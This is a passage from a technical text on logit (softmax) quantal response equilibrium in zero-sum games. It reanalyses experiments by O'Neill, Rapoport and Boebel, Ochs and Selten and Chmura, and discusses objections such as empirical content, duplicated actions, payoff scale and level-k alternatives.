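The loser of each round pays the winner 5 cents. Because each round has only two possible outcomes, a player's attitude to risk cannot affect the minimax prediction.

Let p be the row player's probability of playing the joker and q the column player's, and suppose each player divides the remaining probability equally among the number cards. The row player's joker wins with probability q, and each of her number cards wins with probability 2(1 − q)/3. These two probabilities are equal at q = 0.4. The same calculation for the column player gives p = 0.4, and the row player then wins 40% of the rounds.

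Softmax players cannot both play the joker 40% of the time, because all four cards would then do equally well and each player would use each card a quarter of the time. The row player plays the joker more than a quarter of the time only if it wins more often than a number card, which requires the column player to play the joker more than 40% of the time. The column player does that only if the joker loses less often than a number card, which requires the row player to play the joker less than 40% of the time.

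The size of these departures depends on λ. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 cents, which makes the difference between winning and losing 9.13 cents, and estimated λ at about 1.3, according to Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*. The logit equilibrium then satisfies

log[3p/(1 − p)] = 19.8(q − 0.4),

log[3q/(1 − q)] = −19.8(p − 0.4),

where 19.8 is 1.3 × 9.13 × 5/3. The solution is p = 0.359 and q = 0.426.

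O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play 105 rounds each. The row players chose the joker about 36% of the time and the column players about 43%, while minimax play predicts 40% for both. Logit equilibrium, with one parameter, reproduces the direction of both departures and almost exactly their size.

### Why winning rates hardly separate the theories

The row player's winning rate in this game is 0.4 + (5/3)(p − 0.4)(q − 0.4), which has the same form as the payoff formula for two-by-two games. At the fitted equilibrium, p − 0.4 is −0.041 and q − 0.4 is +0.026. Their product is about −0.001, so her winning rate falls only from 0.400 to 0.398.

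| λ (per 1982 cent) | Row player's joker | Column player's joker | Row player's winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.438 |
| 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| 1.3 | 0.359 | 0.426 | 0.398 |
| ∞ | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

O'Neill's row players won about 41% of their rounds. If the 2,625 rounds were independent, that rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so it is compatible with both 40.0% and 39.8%. An experimenter would need about 300,000 rounds to make the difference between those two figures twice the standard error. The frequency of jokers is far more informative, because a drop from 40% to 36% is about four standard errors in O'Neill's sample.

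Another way to compare logit equilibrium with minimax play is by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a theory assigns to the data. If players are at the logit equilibrium with λ = 1.3, observing both cards in a round raises its log-likelihood relative to that of minimax play by 0.0049 on average. Observing only who won raises it by 0.0000066, about 740 times less. Even a perfectly measured winning rate could mislead, because players with λ = 0.30 and exact maximisers both produce a rate of 0.400.

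These calculations assume that rounds are independent, but Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, found strong serial correlation in the choices of O'Neill's subjects. Several players' choices also depended significantly on their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal found no movement towards minimax play with experience, and concluded that the data support minimax less than O'Neill had indicated. Serial correlation is also a problem for the logit equilibrium, which can match the overall frequencies but assumes that players draw from the same distribution every round. Because the choices are correlated, the true standard errors may differ from those above.

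### A game with five actions

Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel published a similar experiment in 1992, in which each player had five actions. The row player gained 10 when she won and lost 6 otherwise.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | lose | lose | lose | lose |
| 2 | lose | lose | win | win | win |
| 3 | lose | win | lose | lose | win |
| 4 | lose | win | lose | win | lose |
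| 5 | lose | win | win | lose | lose |

The optimal strategy for both players is to choose action 1 with probability 3/8, action 2 with probability 1/4 and each of the others with probability 1/8. The row player then wins 3/8 of the rounds on average, so she breaks even with payoffs of 10 for a win and −6 for a loss.

McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of λ for this experiment was about 0.25, again in 1982 cents. At that precision, play is far from optimal:

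| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Each of actions 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, both players | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Logit equilibrium, row player | 0.195 | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Logit equilibrium, column player | 0.357 | 0.144 | 0.166 |

The row player uses action 1 barely half as often as minimax play requires, yet she wins 37.46% of the time, compared with 37.50% under minimax play. This is partly a coincidence, because her winning rate passes through 37.5% as λ rises. It starts at 40% when both players choose uniformly, falls through 37.5% just below λ = 0.25, reaches about 37.0% at λ = 0.5 and later returns to 37.5%.

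The two fitted precisions remain far apart after adjusting for the stakes. When payoffs are measured in wins instead of cents, λ is about 11.9 in O'Neill's game and 2.9 in Rapoport and Boebel's. This comparison does not settle whether such estimates describe anything that carries over from one game to another.

McKelvey and Palfrey also refitted Bernhardt Lieberman's data from a three-by-three game, published in 1960. The game has a saddle point in pure strategies, so minimax theory predicts that each player will always make the same choice, while the logit equilibrium allows for other choices.

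### A player's own payoffs, and two ways to estimate λ

Jack Ochs's 1995 experiment with a version of matching pennies that is not zero-sum shows the own-payoff effect. The row player receives 4 if both players choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second. The column player receives 1 if the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses her first action half the time and the column player chooses his first action one fifth of the time.

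At every finite positive λ, a softmax row player chooses her first action more than half the time. Ochs's row players did so in the first 48 of 52 rounds:

| Rounds | Row player's first action | Column player's first action | λ from the equilibrium method | λ from the payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
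| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | infinite | 0 |

The two estimates come from different procedures. In the equilibrium method, which McKelvey and Palfrey used, the analyst follows the curve of logit equilibria and picks the point that makes the data most likely. In the payoff method, the analyst calculates each action's average payoff against the observed frequencies, then finds the λ whose softmax responses to those fixed payoffs best match the choices.

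If players are at a logit equilibrium and there is enough data, both methods give the same λ. Bland and Turocy found the widest possible disagreement in the last four rounds. Row players used their first action 45.5% of the time and column players used theirs 28.5% of the time, close to the Nash frequencies of 50% and 20%. The logit curve never enters the region where the row player uses her first action less than half the time, and the closest fit is the end of the curve, where λ is infinite. But the first action earned more for both kinds of player (1.14 on average against 0.72 for row players), so both chose their worse action more than half the time. No positive λ can produce such choices, so the payoff method returns zero.

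Four rounds are too few to settle the matter, and the number of choices behind each round is unclear. Turocy reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates but obtained a log-likelihood of −2,796 for the first block, compared with their −1,747, and could not explain the gap. The difference probably comes from the sample size. Turocy assumed 2,048 choices per player role, but log-likelihood is proportional to the number of choices, and 1,280 would give −1,748. Scaled down by the same ratio, the last block has 320 choices per role, which puts the row players' 45.5% only about 1.6 standard errors below one half. An infinite λ estimated from such data is weak evidence that the players had learned to maximise exactly.

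The methods also differ when the model is true. Turocy simulated Ochs's game 100 times with λ = 1.5 and 50 rounds each:

| | Equilibrium method | Payoff method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Median estimate | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| Standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Range | 0 to 5.2 | 0 to 5.4 |

The payoff method gave the lower estimate in most of the simulations. Sampling error was a bigger problem for both methods than this bias, since 50 rounds from the same players can produce an estimate of pure guessing or near-perfect play. The payoff method is faster. Turocy puts the practical limit of the equilibrium method at about 100 strategies in total, whereas the payoff method remains easy to use in much larger games and when the analyst also estimates something else, such as risk aversion.

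### Six constant-sum games in Bonn

*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) reports the largest laboratory comparison. In the experiment, 864 students at the University of Bonn played 12 two-by-two games, six of them constant-sum. Each student played one game for 200 rounds, always in the same role, against opponents drawn at random from a group of four. Twelve separate groups played each constant-sum game. Selten and Chmura emphasised constant-sum games because subjects in a pilot experiment with a different kind of game had reported trying to cooperate, which is pointless when one player's gain is the other's loss.

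In their Game 1, the two payoffs always add up to 18. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 |
| Down | 9 | 10 |

The row player's optimal strategy is to play Up 1/11 of the time, and the column player's is to play Left 10/11 of the time, which gives a value of 9.09. In the experiment, row players chose Up with frequency 0.079, which is close to optimal. Column players chose Left with frequency 0.690, so they chose Right, where they could win 18, more than three times as often as they should have.

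For this game, Bland and Turocy estimate λ at 1.23 with the equilibrium method and 1.07 with the payoff method. They also prove that in any two-by-two constant-sum game, the frequencies fitted by the payoff method lie on the curve of logit equilibria, provided its estimate is not uniform play. But those frequencies generally correspond to a different λ from the method's estimate.

All six games have D = 11 in the two-by-two formula, so the frequencies alone are enough to calculate how far the payoff should move from the minimax value. The next table compares minimax play, the logit equilibrium with λ = 1.2 in every game, and the data. Each pair of numbers gives the frequencies of Up and Left, and the last two columns give the shift in the row player's payoff.

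| Game | Minimax | Logit, λ = 1.2 | Observed | Shift at logit equilibrium | Shift at observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.039, 0.666 | 0.079, 0.690 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.182, 0.727 | 0.152, 0.597 | 0.217, 0.527 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.273, 0.909 | 0.172, 0.790 | 0.198, 0.793 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.364, 0.818 | 0.282, 0.747 | 0.286, 0.736 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
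| 5 | 0.364, 0.727 | 0.311, 0.667 | 0.327, 0.664 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 6 | 0.455, 0.636 | 0.420, 0.612 | 0.445, 0.596 | +0.01 | +0.00 |

In all six games, the column players chose Left less often than minimax play requires, as the logit equilibrium predicts. The row players chose Up less often than minimax play requires in five of the games. In those five, the payoff shifted in the predicted direction, and in Games 3 to 6 the size of the shift was also close to the prediction.

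Game 2 is the exception. The row players chose Up slightly more often than is optimal, which made Right the better action for the column players. Softmax column players would therefore choose Right more than half the time, but the actual ones chose Left 53% of the time. The row players' excess of 0.035 is only about two standard errors, judging from the variation between groups, so chance could account for it.

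Every observed shift is less than 1.5% of the game's value, even though some frequencies are more than 0.2 away from the minimax prediction. The shifts in the last column assume that the players' choices were independent. If both players changed their behaviour over the 200 rounds, actual average earnings could differ slightly from these figures.

### The contest with rival models

Selten and Chmura used these data to compare Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium with three other models.

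In action-sampling equilibrium, a player remembers seven of the opponents' past actions and best-responds to that sample. In Game 1, a row player chooses Up only if all seven were Left, and a column player chooses Left only if all seven were Down. If p is the frequency of Up and q the frequency of Left, then p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷. The solution is p = 0.057 and q = 0.664.

In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player tries each action six times and picks the one with the higher total payoff. The row player again chooses Up only if Up met Left in every trial, and the column player chooses Left unless Right won him 18 in at least one trial. Apart from rare ties, the equations are the same with an exponent of 6 instead of 7, and they give frequencies of 0.071 for Up and 0.645 for Left. In both models, the noise comes from small samples, and players choose without error once they have drawn them.

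In impulse balance equilibrium, players react to missed payoffs instead of optimising. After each round, a player feels an impulse towards the other action if it would have given a higher payoff, and the size of the impulse is the difference. Losses, measured from the highest payoff the player could have guaranteed with a single action, count double. At equilibrium, each player's expected impulses towards the two actions are equal.

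Selten and Chmura scored each model by the squared distance between its two predicted frequencies and the frequencies observed in each group. They ranked impulse balance first and the logit equilibrium fourth, ahead of only Nash equilibrium. For the logit equilibrium, they used the same λ in all 12 games, and its value of 8.84 was so high that the predictions barely differed from Nash play.

That λ was far too high. When Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and corrected some errors, Nash equilibrium was clearly the worst model and the other four performed about equally well. The effect is easy to reproduce for the constant-sum games by applying Selten and Chmura's measure to the predictions in the table above:

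| Model | Mean squared distance, six constant-sum games |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (minimax) | 0.0289 |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 8.84 | 0.0242 |
| Impulse balance | 0.0101 |
| Action sampling, seven observations | 0.0095 |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 1.2 | 0.0084 |
| Payoff sampling, six trials per action | 0.0073 |
| Variation between groups | 0.0062 |

The last row is a lower bound on the error of any model that makes one prediction per game, because such a model cannot account for differences between groups playing the same game. After subtracting that bound, the logit equilibrium with λ = 1.2 has about a tenth of the error of Nash equilibrium, and most of its remaining error comes from Game 2. The comparison with payoff sampling slightly favours the logit equilibrium, because λ = 1.2 suits these six games, whereas Selten and Chmura chose the sample size for payoff sampling to fit all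 12.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four models were equally good. In their new tests on the constant-sum games, all four beat Nash equilibrium, and payoff sampling beat the logit equilibrium by a statistically significant margin. None of their comparisons among the four significantly favoured the logit equilibrium.

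Brunner and his co-authors also argued that impulse balance succeeds because it counts losses double. In earlier experiments by other researchers, the rival models outperformed impulse balance once they included the same loss aversion. Selten and colleagues replied that this does not hold in the Bonn data. In the constant-sum games, adding loss aversion made the logit equilibrium fit significantly worse.

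The number of parameters a model can adjust matters as much as its average error. Selten and Chmura point out that each game has only two frequencies to predict, so fitting a separate λ to each game "does half the job". Nash equilibrium and impulse balance have no parameters to adjust. Across the four sets of estimates in the exchange, λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, and the best sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12. The good fit at λ = 1.2 is therefore more informative than six separate fits would be, but it doesn't determine λ for a new experiment.

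### Optimal opponents and professional players

A more direct test removes the feedback between players by having the opponent play a fixed optimal strategy that makes every action equally good. Softmax theory then predicts uniform play at any λ, while minimax theory predicts the optimal mixture.

Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, had people play against a computer that used its equilibrium mixture. In the zero-sum game, only a minority of subjects chose in a way that fit their own equilibrium strategy, and more chose in a way that fit equal probabilities. This result fits softmax theory but cannot be used to estimate λ, because exact maximisers who break ties at random would behave the same way. Earnings are also uninformative, since every strategy earns the minimax value on average against this computer.

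Selten and Chmura suggest that people may come closer to minimax play when they face the same opponent repeatedly, because they worry about being predictable. Professional athletes have strong reasons to worry about this. *Nash at Wimbledon* tests whether tennis players win equally often with serves to the left and to the right, as minimax play requires when they use both directions. If the theory held exactly, about 5% of the test's p-values would be below 0.05. For women, who hit about 150,000 of the serves in the data, the share was 44.9% on first serves and 16.0% on second serves. For men's second serves, almost no p-values were that low. Even the women's results were far closer to the theory than those of subjects in comparable laboratory experiments, including O'Neill's.

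Win rates like these limit how imprecise a softmax server can be. A softmax server who aims left 60% of the time must win more often on that side, by log(1.5)/λ if λ is measured per point won. At the precision fitted to O'Neill's students, about 11.9 per win, that difference would be 3.4 percentage points. A single match has too few serves to detect a gap that small, but hundreds of thousands of serves are enough.

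Experience on the field may not carry over to the laboratory. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional soccer players behaved consistently with minimax play in experimental zero-sum games. Wooders re-examined the same data in 2010 and found them inconsistent with minimax play in several respects, according to Okano's *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment* (2014).

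## Objections to the softmax model and what they change

A logit equilibrium that fits laboratory choices well is weak evidence for the model if quantal response can fit any choices, as it can in its most general form.

### Whether quantal response can fit any data

In the general model, the random shocks to payoffs need not follow the Gumbel distribution that produces softmax. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, for any finite game and any choice frequencies that give every action some probability, suitable shocks make those frequencies an equilibrium. This remains true if the shocks must average zero and be either independent across actions or identically distributed. Only requiring both independence and identical distributions restricts the possible frequencies.

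With two actions, their construction needs only a few numbers. Suppose that both players in the running example, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, choose their first action 90% of the time. The column player then loses 1.8 on average with column 1 and 0.1 with column 2, so column 1 is much worse for him. Let the shock to column 1 be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and let column 2 have no shock. A shock of +2 outweighs the payoff difference of 1.7, so he picks column 1 90% of the time. The row player earns 1.8 with row 1 and 0.1 with row 2. If only row 2 has a shock, equal to +2 with probability 0.1 and −2/9 otherwise, she picks row 1 90% of the time. In this quantal response equilibrium she receives 1.63 on average, more than twice the minimax value.

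The construction with identical distributions relies on correlated shocks. The shock to column 2 is uniform between −10 and 10. The shock to column 1 is that same shock plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 10. Both shocks are then uniform between −10 and 10, but the shock to column 1 is larger by 2 nine times in ten.

Similar shocks exist for every pair of frequencies, so the unrestricted theory allows any payoff strictly between 0 and 2 in this game. Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game, however often people play it, is uninformative unless the analyst restricts the shocks in advance. They do not reject quantal response for this reason.

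Goeree and colleagues responded to an earlier draft of that paper by restricting behaviour directly. Their regular quantal response equilibrium requires four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: choice probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
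- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

Within a single game, most of the restriction on play comes from monotonicity. In the running example, it requires her to play row 1 more than half the time exactly when he plays column 1 more than a third of the time, and him to play column 1 more than half the time exactly when she plays row 1 less than a third of the time. Only 5/36 of all pairs of frequencies, about 14%, meet both conditions.

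| Restriction on the noise | Pairs of frequencies allowed | Payoffs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks that average zero | All | 0 to 2 |
| The four axioms | 14% of all pairs | 0.5 to 1 |
| Logit, separate precisions | The same 14% | 0.5 to 1 |
| Logit, one common precision | A single curve | 0.657 to 0.75 |

The second and third rows agree because, for any pair that satisfies the axioms, the two softmax equations have a solution with positive λ1 and λ2. The exponential formula therefore adds no restriction beyond the axioms in this game unless one also assumes some relation between the two precisions.

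The logit model rules out more behaviour when players have more actions. With three actions each, behaviour has four free frequencies, but the logit equilibria with a common λ still lie on curves. Haile and colleagues show that this restriction can still be mild in practice, using Lieberman's three-by-three zero-sum game with a saddle point. Once λ is high enough that each player almost never chooses one especially risky action, the logit equilibria include nearly every split between the other two actions in which the saddle-point action is more common. They recommend computing the range of possible logit outcomes for a game before treating a good fit as evidence.

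The axioms are also assumptions, and ordinary-looking shocks can violate them. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3 with independent normal shocks, whose variance is 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the others. The worst option then looks best about 26% of the time (their estimate, near one half, is too high), while the middle option almost never does. They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. Exchangeable shocks guarantee monotonicity, where exchangeable means that relabelling the actions leaves the shocks' joint distribution unchanged.

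Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare games. If the distribution of shocks stays the same when payoffs change, a larger payoff advantage can never make an action less frequent in a game with two actions. The six constant-sum games from Bonn allow a rough check, with 15 pairs of games to compare for each role. In 14 of them, row players chose Up more often in the game where Up had the larger payoff advantage. The same held for column players and Left in 13 pairs. In all three exceptions, the two frequencies differ by less than 0.06. The unrestricted theory does not predict this agreement, so it is evidence for a stable pattern of noise.

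### Listing the same action twice

Suppose the running example lists row 1 twice, so that the row player chooses among (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The duplicate doesn't let her do anything new, and the minimax value is still 2/3. But a softmax player gives the duplicate as much weight as the original, which doubles the total weight of row 1. With λ = 2 for both players, the equilibrium changes as follows.

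| Version of the game | Row 1, all copies | Column 1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.658 |
| Row 1 listed twice | 0.528 | 0.237 | 0.610 |
| Row 2 listed twice | 0.409 | 0.388 | 0.679 |
| Row 1 listed without limit | 1 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

Copying row 1 makes her shortfall from the minimax value about six times as large, and copying row 2 turns it into a gain. Both the size and the direction of the payoff shift can therefore depend on how the analyst writes down the game.

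Gerard Debreu raised this problem in 1960, and economists usually illustrate it with a traveller who likes a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally. Softmax gives each a probability of 1/3, but the colour of a bus should not matter, so one would expect the traveller to take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. Softmax gives 1/3 because it follows Luce's assumption that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. In the game, the two copies of row 1 receive independent random shocks, so row 1 has two chances of a high shock. If both copies received the same shock, copying the row would change nothing.

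Experimenters face a version of this problem when they choose how to record decisions. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studies a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. At λ = 0, the move-by-move logit model predicts that the first player stops immediately with probability 1/2, whether subjects decide one move at a time or submit a complete plan. The prediction falls to 1/4 if they choose from a reduced list that omits redundant instructions.

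Whether adding a copy of a row should matter depends on where the noise comes from. A player who presses one of three buttons at random will choose row 1 two-thirds of the time if two of the buttons select it. But if the noise comes from misjudging how much row 1 is worth, the player should misjudge both copies in the same way.

Nested logit handles the second case by grouping similar actions. Ling and colleagues extended it to zero-sum games. Each group has a parameter s, which is 1 if shocks within the group are independent and approaches 0 as they become identical. Two copies of an action together have 2^s times the weight of one. In the game with row 1 listed twice, the payoff is 0.610 at s = 1 and 0.637 at s = 0.5, and it approaches 0.658, its value without the duplicate, as s approaches 0. Because the equilibrium is still the unique saddle point of a regularised payoff, much of the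 earlier theory still applies. The analyst must know the groups in advance.

A simpler repair is to use a non-uniform reference distribution ρ, with the probability of action i proportional to ρ_i exp(λu_i), as in the algorithms with a reference strategy. Plain softmax uses a uniform reference, an assumption that *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) states explicitly. Reference weights of 1/4 for each copy of row 1 and 1/2 for row 2 restore the original equilibrium. The equilibrium is still unique, because the reference weights cancel when one subtracts the logarithms of two supposed solutions.

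Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, derive such unequal weights from a model of optimism. Their players know the distribution of each action's shock but not how the shocks are correlated, and they assume the correlation that makes the best option look as good as possible. If each shock follows a suitable exponential distribution, the result is softmax with reference weights. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) adds a bonus to actions that attract attention, which in the logit case also gives those actions larger reference weights.

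However, free reference weights bring back the problem of empirical content. For any frequencies x and y, setting ρ_i proportional to x_i exp(−λ1(Ay)_i) makes x the row player's response to y, and similar weights work for the column player. In the running example, if both references are (1/3, 2/3), the players use their optimal strategies at every precision and the payoff stays at 2/3. The analyst therefore has to set the weights from the description of the game, or from other data, before looking at the choices to be explained.

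Changing the noise distribution only partly fixes softmax's sensitivity to duplicate options. Gui and Taşkesen compare a train worth 1 with K identical buses worth 0.9 each. Under softmax with λ = 1, the probability of taking the train falls from 52% with one bus to 10% with ten, and approaches zero as K grows. With uniformly distributed shocks of width 1, their optimistic model gives 55% and 18%, and the probability never falls below 10%. But when the train and the buses are equally good, this model gives the train a probability of 1/(K + 1), just as softmax does, so it doesn't solve Debreu's original problem.

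### Raising the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by ten does not change how exact maximisers play, but it has the same effect on softmax play as multiplying λ by ten. The model therefore predicts play close to minimax when the stakes are high enough. In the running example with λ = 1 for both players, raising the prizes to 20 and 10 lowers her probability of row 1 from 0.522 to 0.359 and his probability of column 1 from 0.362 to 0.314. The payoff falls from 0.683 to 0.665 once the new payoff is divided by ten.

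Some dependence on stakes is plausible, because people may take more care when more money is involved. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) defends this dependence for that reason. Any fixed, continuous rule for noisy choice must also depend on either the scale of payoffs or a constant added to all of them. With two actions, a rule that ignores added constants can use only the payoff difference. If it also ignores scale, it can use only the sign of that difference, so it must jump when the sign changes, as exact maximisation does.

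McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested the prediction in asymmetric two-by-two games, each with a single Nash equilibrium in which both players mix. They varied the size of the payoffs without changing that equilibrium, and found little evidence of the changes that logit equilibrium predicts. A version in which players differ in precision, λ, fitted significantly better. But this does not fully answer the objection, because if each player's λ is fixed, multiplying all payoffs by ten still has the same effect as multiplying every λ by ten.

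Haile and colleagues cite studies by Camerer, Ho and Chong and by Cason and Reynolds suggesting that the amount of noise needed to fit the data varies with the payoff scale. But they also cite a study of the traveler's dilemma in which a single noise distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. It is therefore safest to use an estimate of λ at stakes similar to those at which it was estimated.

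Goeree and colleagues discuss an alternative power law, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to a fixed power. Multiplying all payoffs by ten then leaves play unchanged. They report that this rule fitted better in experiments by Laury and Holt, whose stakes ranged from several dollars to several hundred, because choices did not become less variable as stakes rose.

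Like the payoff-ratio rule, the power law has trouble with added constants and negative payoffs. Suppose the column player in the running example receives a fixed fee and pays his losses out of it. With a power of 1, the row player earns 0.691 on average if the fee is 2 and 0.798 if it is 10.

Precision can also depend on the game. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) ties it to whether repeated noisy responses converge. In the running example, they stop converging at λ ≈ 1.42, or at 0.142 if payoffs are ten times as large. Rescaling the payoffs therefore changes the limiting precision but not play at that limit, as long as both players' payoffs change by the same factor, as they do when a zero-sum matrix is rescaled.

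An observer who knows neither the scale of the payoffs nor the precision λ also can't infer them separately from play. Play with frequencies of 0.522 and 0.362 could come from prizes of 2 and 1 with λ = 1, or from prizes of 0.2 and 0.1 with λ = 10. The minimax value is 0.667 in the first case and 0.067 in the second. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* describes this as being unable to tell careful players at low stakes from careless players at high stakes.

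The paper resolves the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the payoff parameters in advance. It assumes that both players have the same temperature and that payoffs are a known linear function of a few unknown parameters. The softmax equations then determine the parameters and the temperature uniquely if and only if they are informative about every parameter and play is not uniform. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative payoffs are still correct.

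In the running example, suppose an observer knows that the off-diagonal entries are zero and that both players have the same precision. The observer can then infer from the two frequencies that the top-left prize is twice the bottom-right one. If the precisions can differ, the two frequencies are not enough to determine even this ratio. Laboratory experiments avoid part of the problem because the experimenter sets the prizes, but how much the players care about money is still unknown.

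### Correct beliefs about a noisy opponent

Level-k models drop the assumption that players predict each other's frequencies exactly. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, often uniform play. Each higher-level player best-responds to the level directly below. In cognitive hierarchy models, each player above level 0 best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) uses a Poisson distribution for the share of players at each level.

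If level 0 plays uniformly in the running example, a level-1 row player picks row 1 for its larger prize, and a level-1 column player picks column 2 to avoid paying that prize, so the row player gets 0 when they meet. A level-2 row player expects column 2 and switches to row 2, while a level-2 column player expects row 1 and stays with column 2, so the row player gets 1. The row player gets 0 when both players are at level 3, and 2 when both are at level 4. The actions then repeat every four levels.

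*Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) notes that laboratory studies often classify most subjects as level 2 or level 3. The table compares an equal mixture of these two levels with other models of the same game.

| Model | Row 1 | Column 1 | Payoff minus v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 | +0.016 |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 2 | 0.466 | 0.311 | −0.009 |
| Half level 2, half level 3 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.167 |
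| Cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.112 | −0.075 |
| Softmax level 1, λ = 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 | +0.038 |
| Softmax level 2, λ = 1 | 0.533 | 0.296 | −0.022 |

When both players have the same precision, the logit payoff is never more than 0.010 below the minimax value. The payoff is 0.167 below it in the level-k mixture and 0.075 below it in the cognitive hierarchy model. Players in these two models choose without noise but misjudge each other, and this systematic misjudgement lowers the row player's payoff far more in this game than softmax noise does.

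The last two rows combine both kinds of imperfection. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) describes this model, in which each level responds by softmax to the level below. At λ = 1, level-2 players put the payoff below v*, while the logit equilibrium at the same precision puts it above. Each further level adds another softmax response, so play approaches the logit equilibrium only if λ is below about 1.42. At low precision, we can therefore think of correct beliefs as the result of many steps of reasoning.

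Level-k models have their own weakness in the choice of level 0. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) stresses that the predictions depend strongly on this choice, and cites a study in which level-0 play differed significantly from uniform. If level-0 players of the running example always choose the second row or column, two level-2 players meet at the top-left prize and she gets 2 instead of 1. An analyst who picks level 0 after seeing the data has the same kind of freedom as one who picks the shocks.

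Limited computation is another possible source of noise. Ichikawa assumes finite precision partly because some adversaries can take only a few steps of an optimisation algorithm. Such players need not reach the logit equilibrium. If each player starts from uniform play and takes one exponential-weights step of size 1, they play the softmax level-1 strategies in the table, and the payoff is 0.705 instead of 0.683. With more steps, each player reacts to more of the other's adjustments, so the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as the number of steps.

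In cursed equilibrium, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005, players instead underestimate how much an opponent's action reveals about the opponent's private information. In poker, for example, a fully cursed player does not take a large bet as a sign of a strong hand. An ordinary payoff matrix involves no private information, so this model predicts minimax play and no payoff shift in the running example. It can predict a shift in card games, whereas softmax players would interpret the large bet correctly, allowing for the bettor's noise.

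The logit model also assumes that the two players choose independently. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) relaxes this assumption and fits the 12 Bonn games better on average than the logit equilibrium. In a two-by-two game with an interior equilibrium, correlation adds D times the covariance between the players' choices of their first actions to the payoff. With D = 11, as in the constant-sum Bonn games, a covariance of 0.01 moves the payoff by 0.11, about as much as the larger shifts the logit equilibrium predicts for those games.

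*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) weakens the softmax model's assumptions about both choices and beliefs. Players choose an action more often if they believe it has a higher expected payoff. Their beliefs about the opponent's play can be wrong, as long as their own actions have the same payoff ranking under those beliefs as under the opponent's actual play. The model has no parameters, and it predicts sets of choice frequencies instead of single points.

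In the running example, these sets fill the same 14% of frequency pairs as regular quantal response. They form two regions, which touch where she plays each row equally often and he plays column 1 a third of the time. The payoff is above v* in the region where she favours row 1 and below v* in the region where she favours row 2. She only needs to know whether he plays column 1 more or less than a third of the time. The sign rule for two-by-two games therefore still holds with this kind of error in beliefs, but it can fail with the reversed rankings that level-k players can have.

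*S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that M equilibrium sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games. In the running example, they allow any payoff between 0.5 and 1, so M equilibrium alone cannot predict whether noise helps or hurts the row player.
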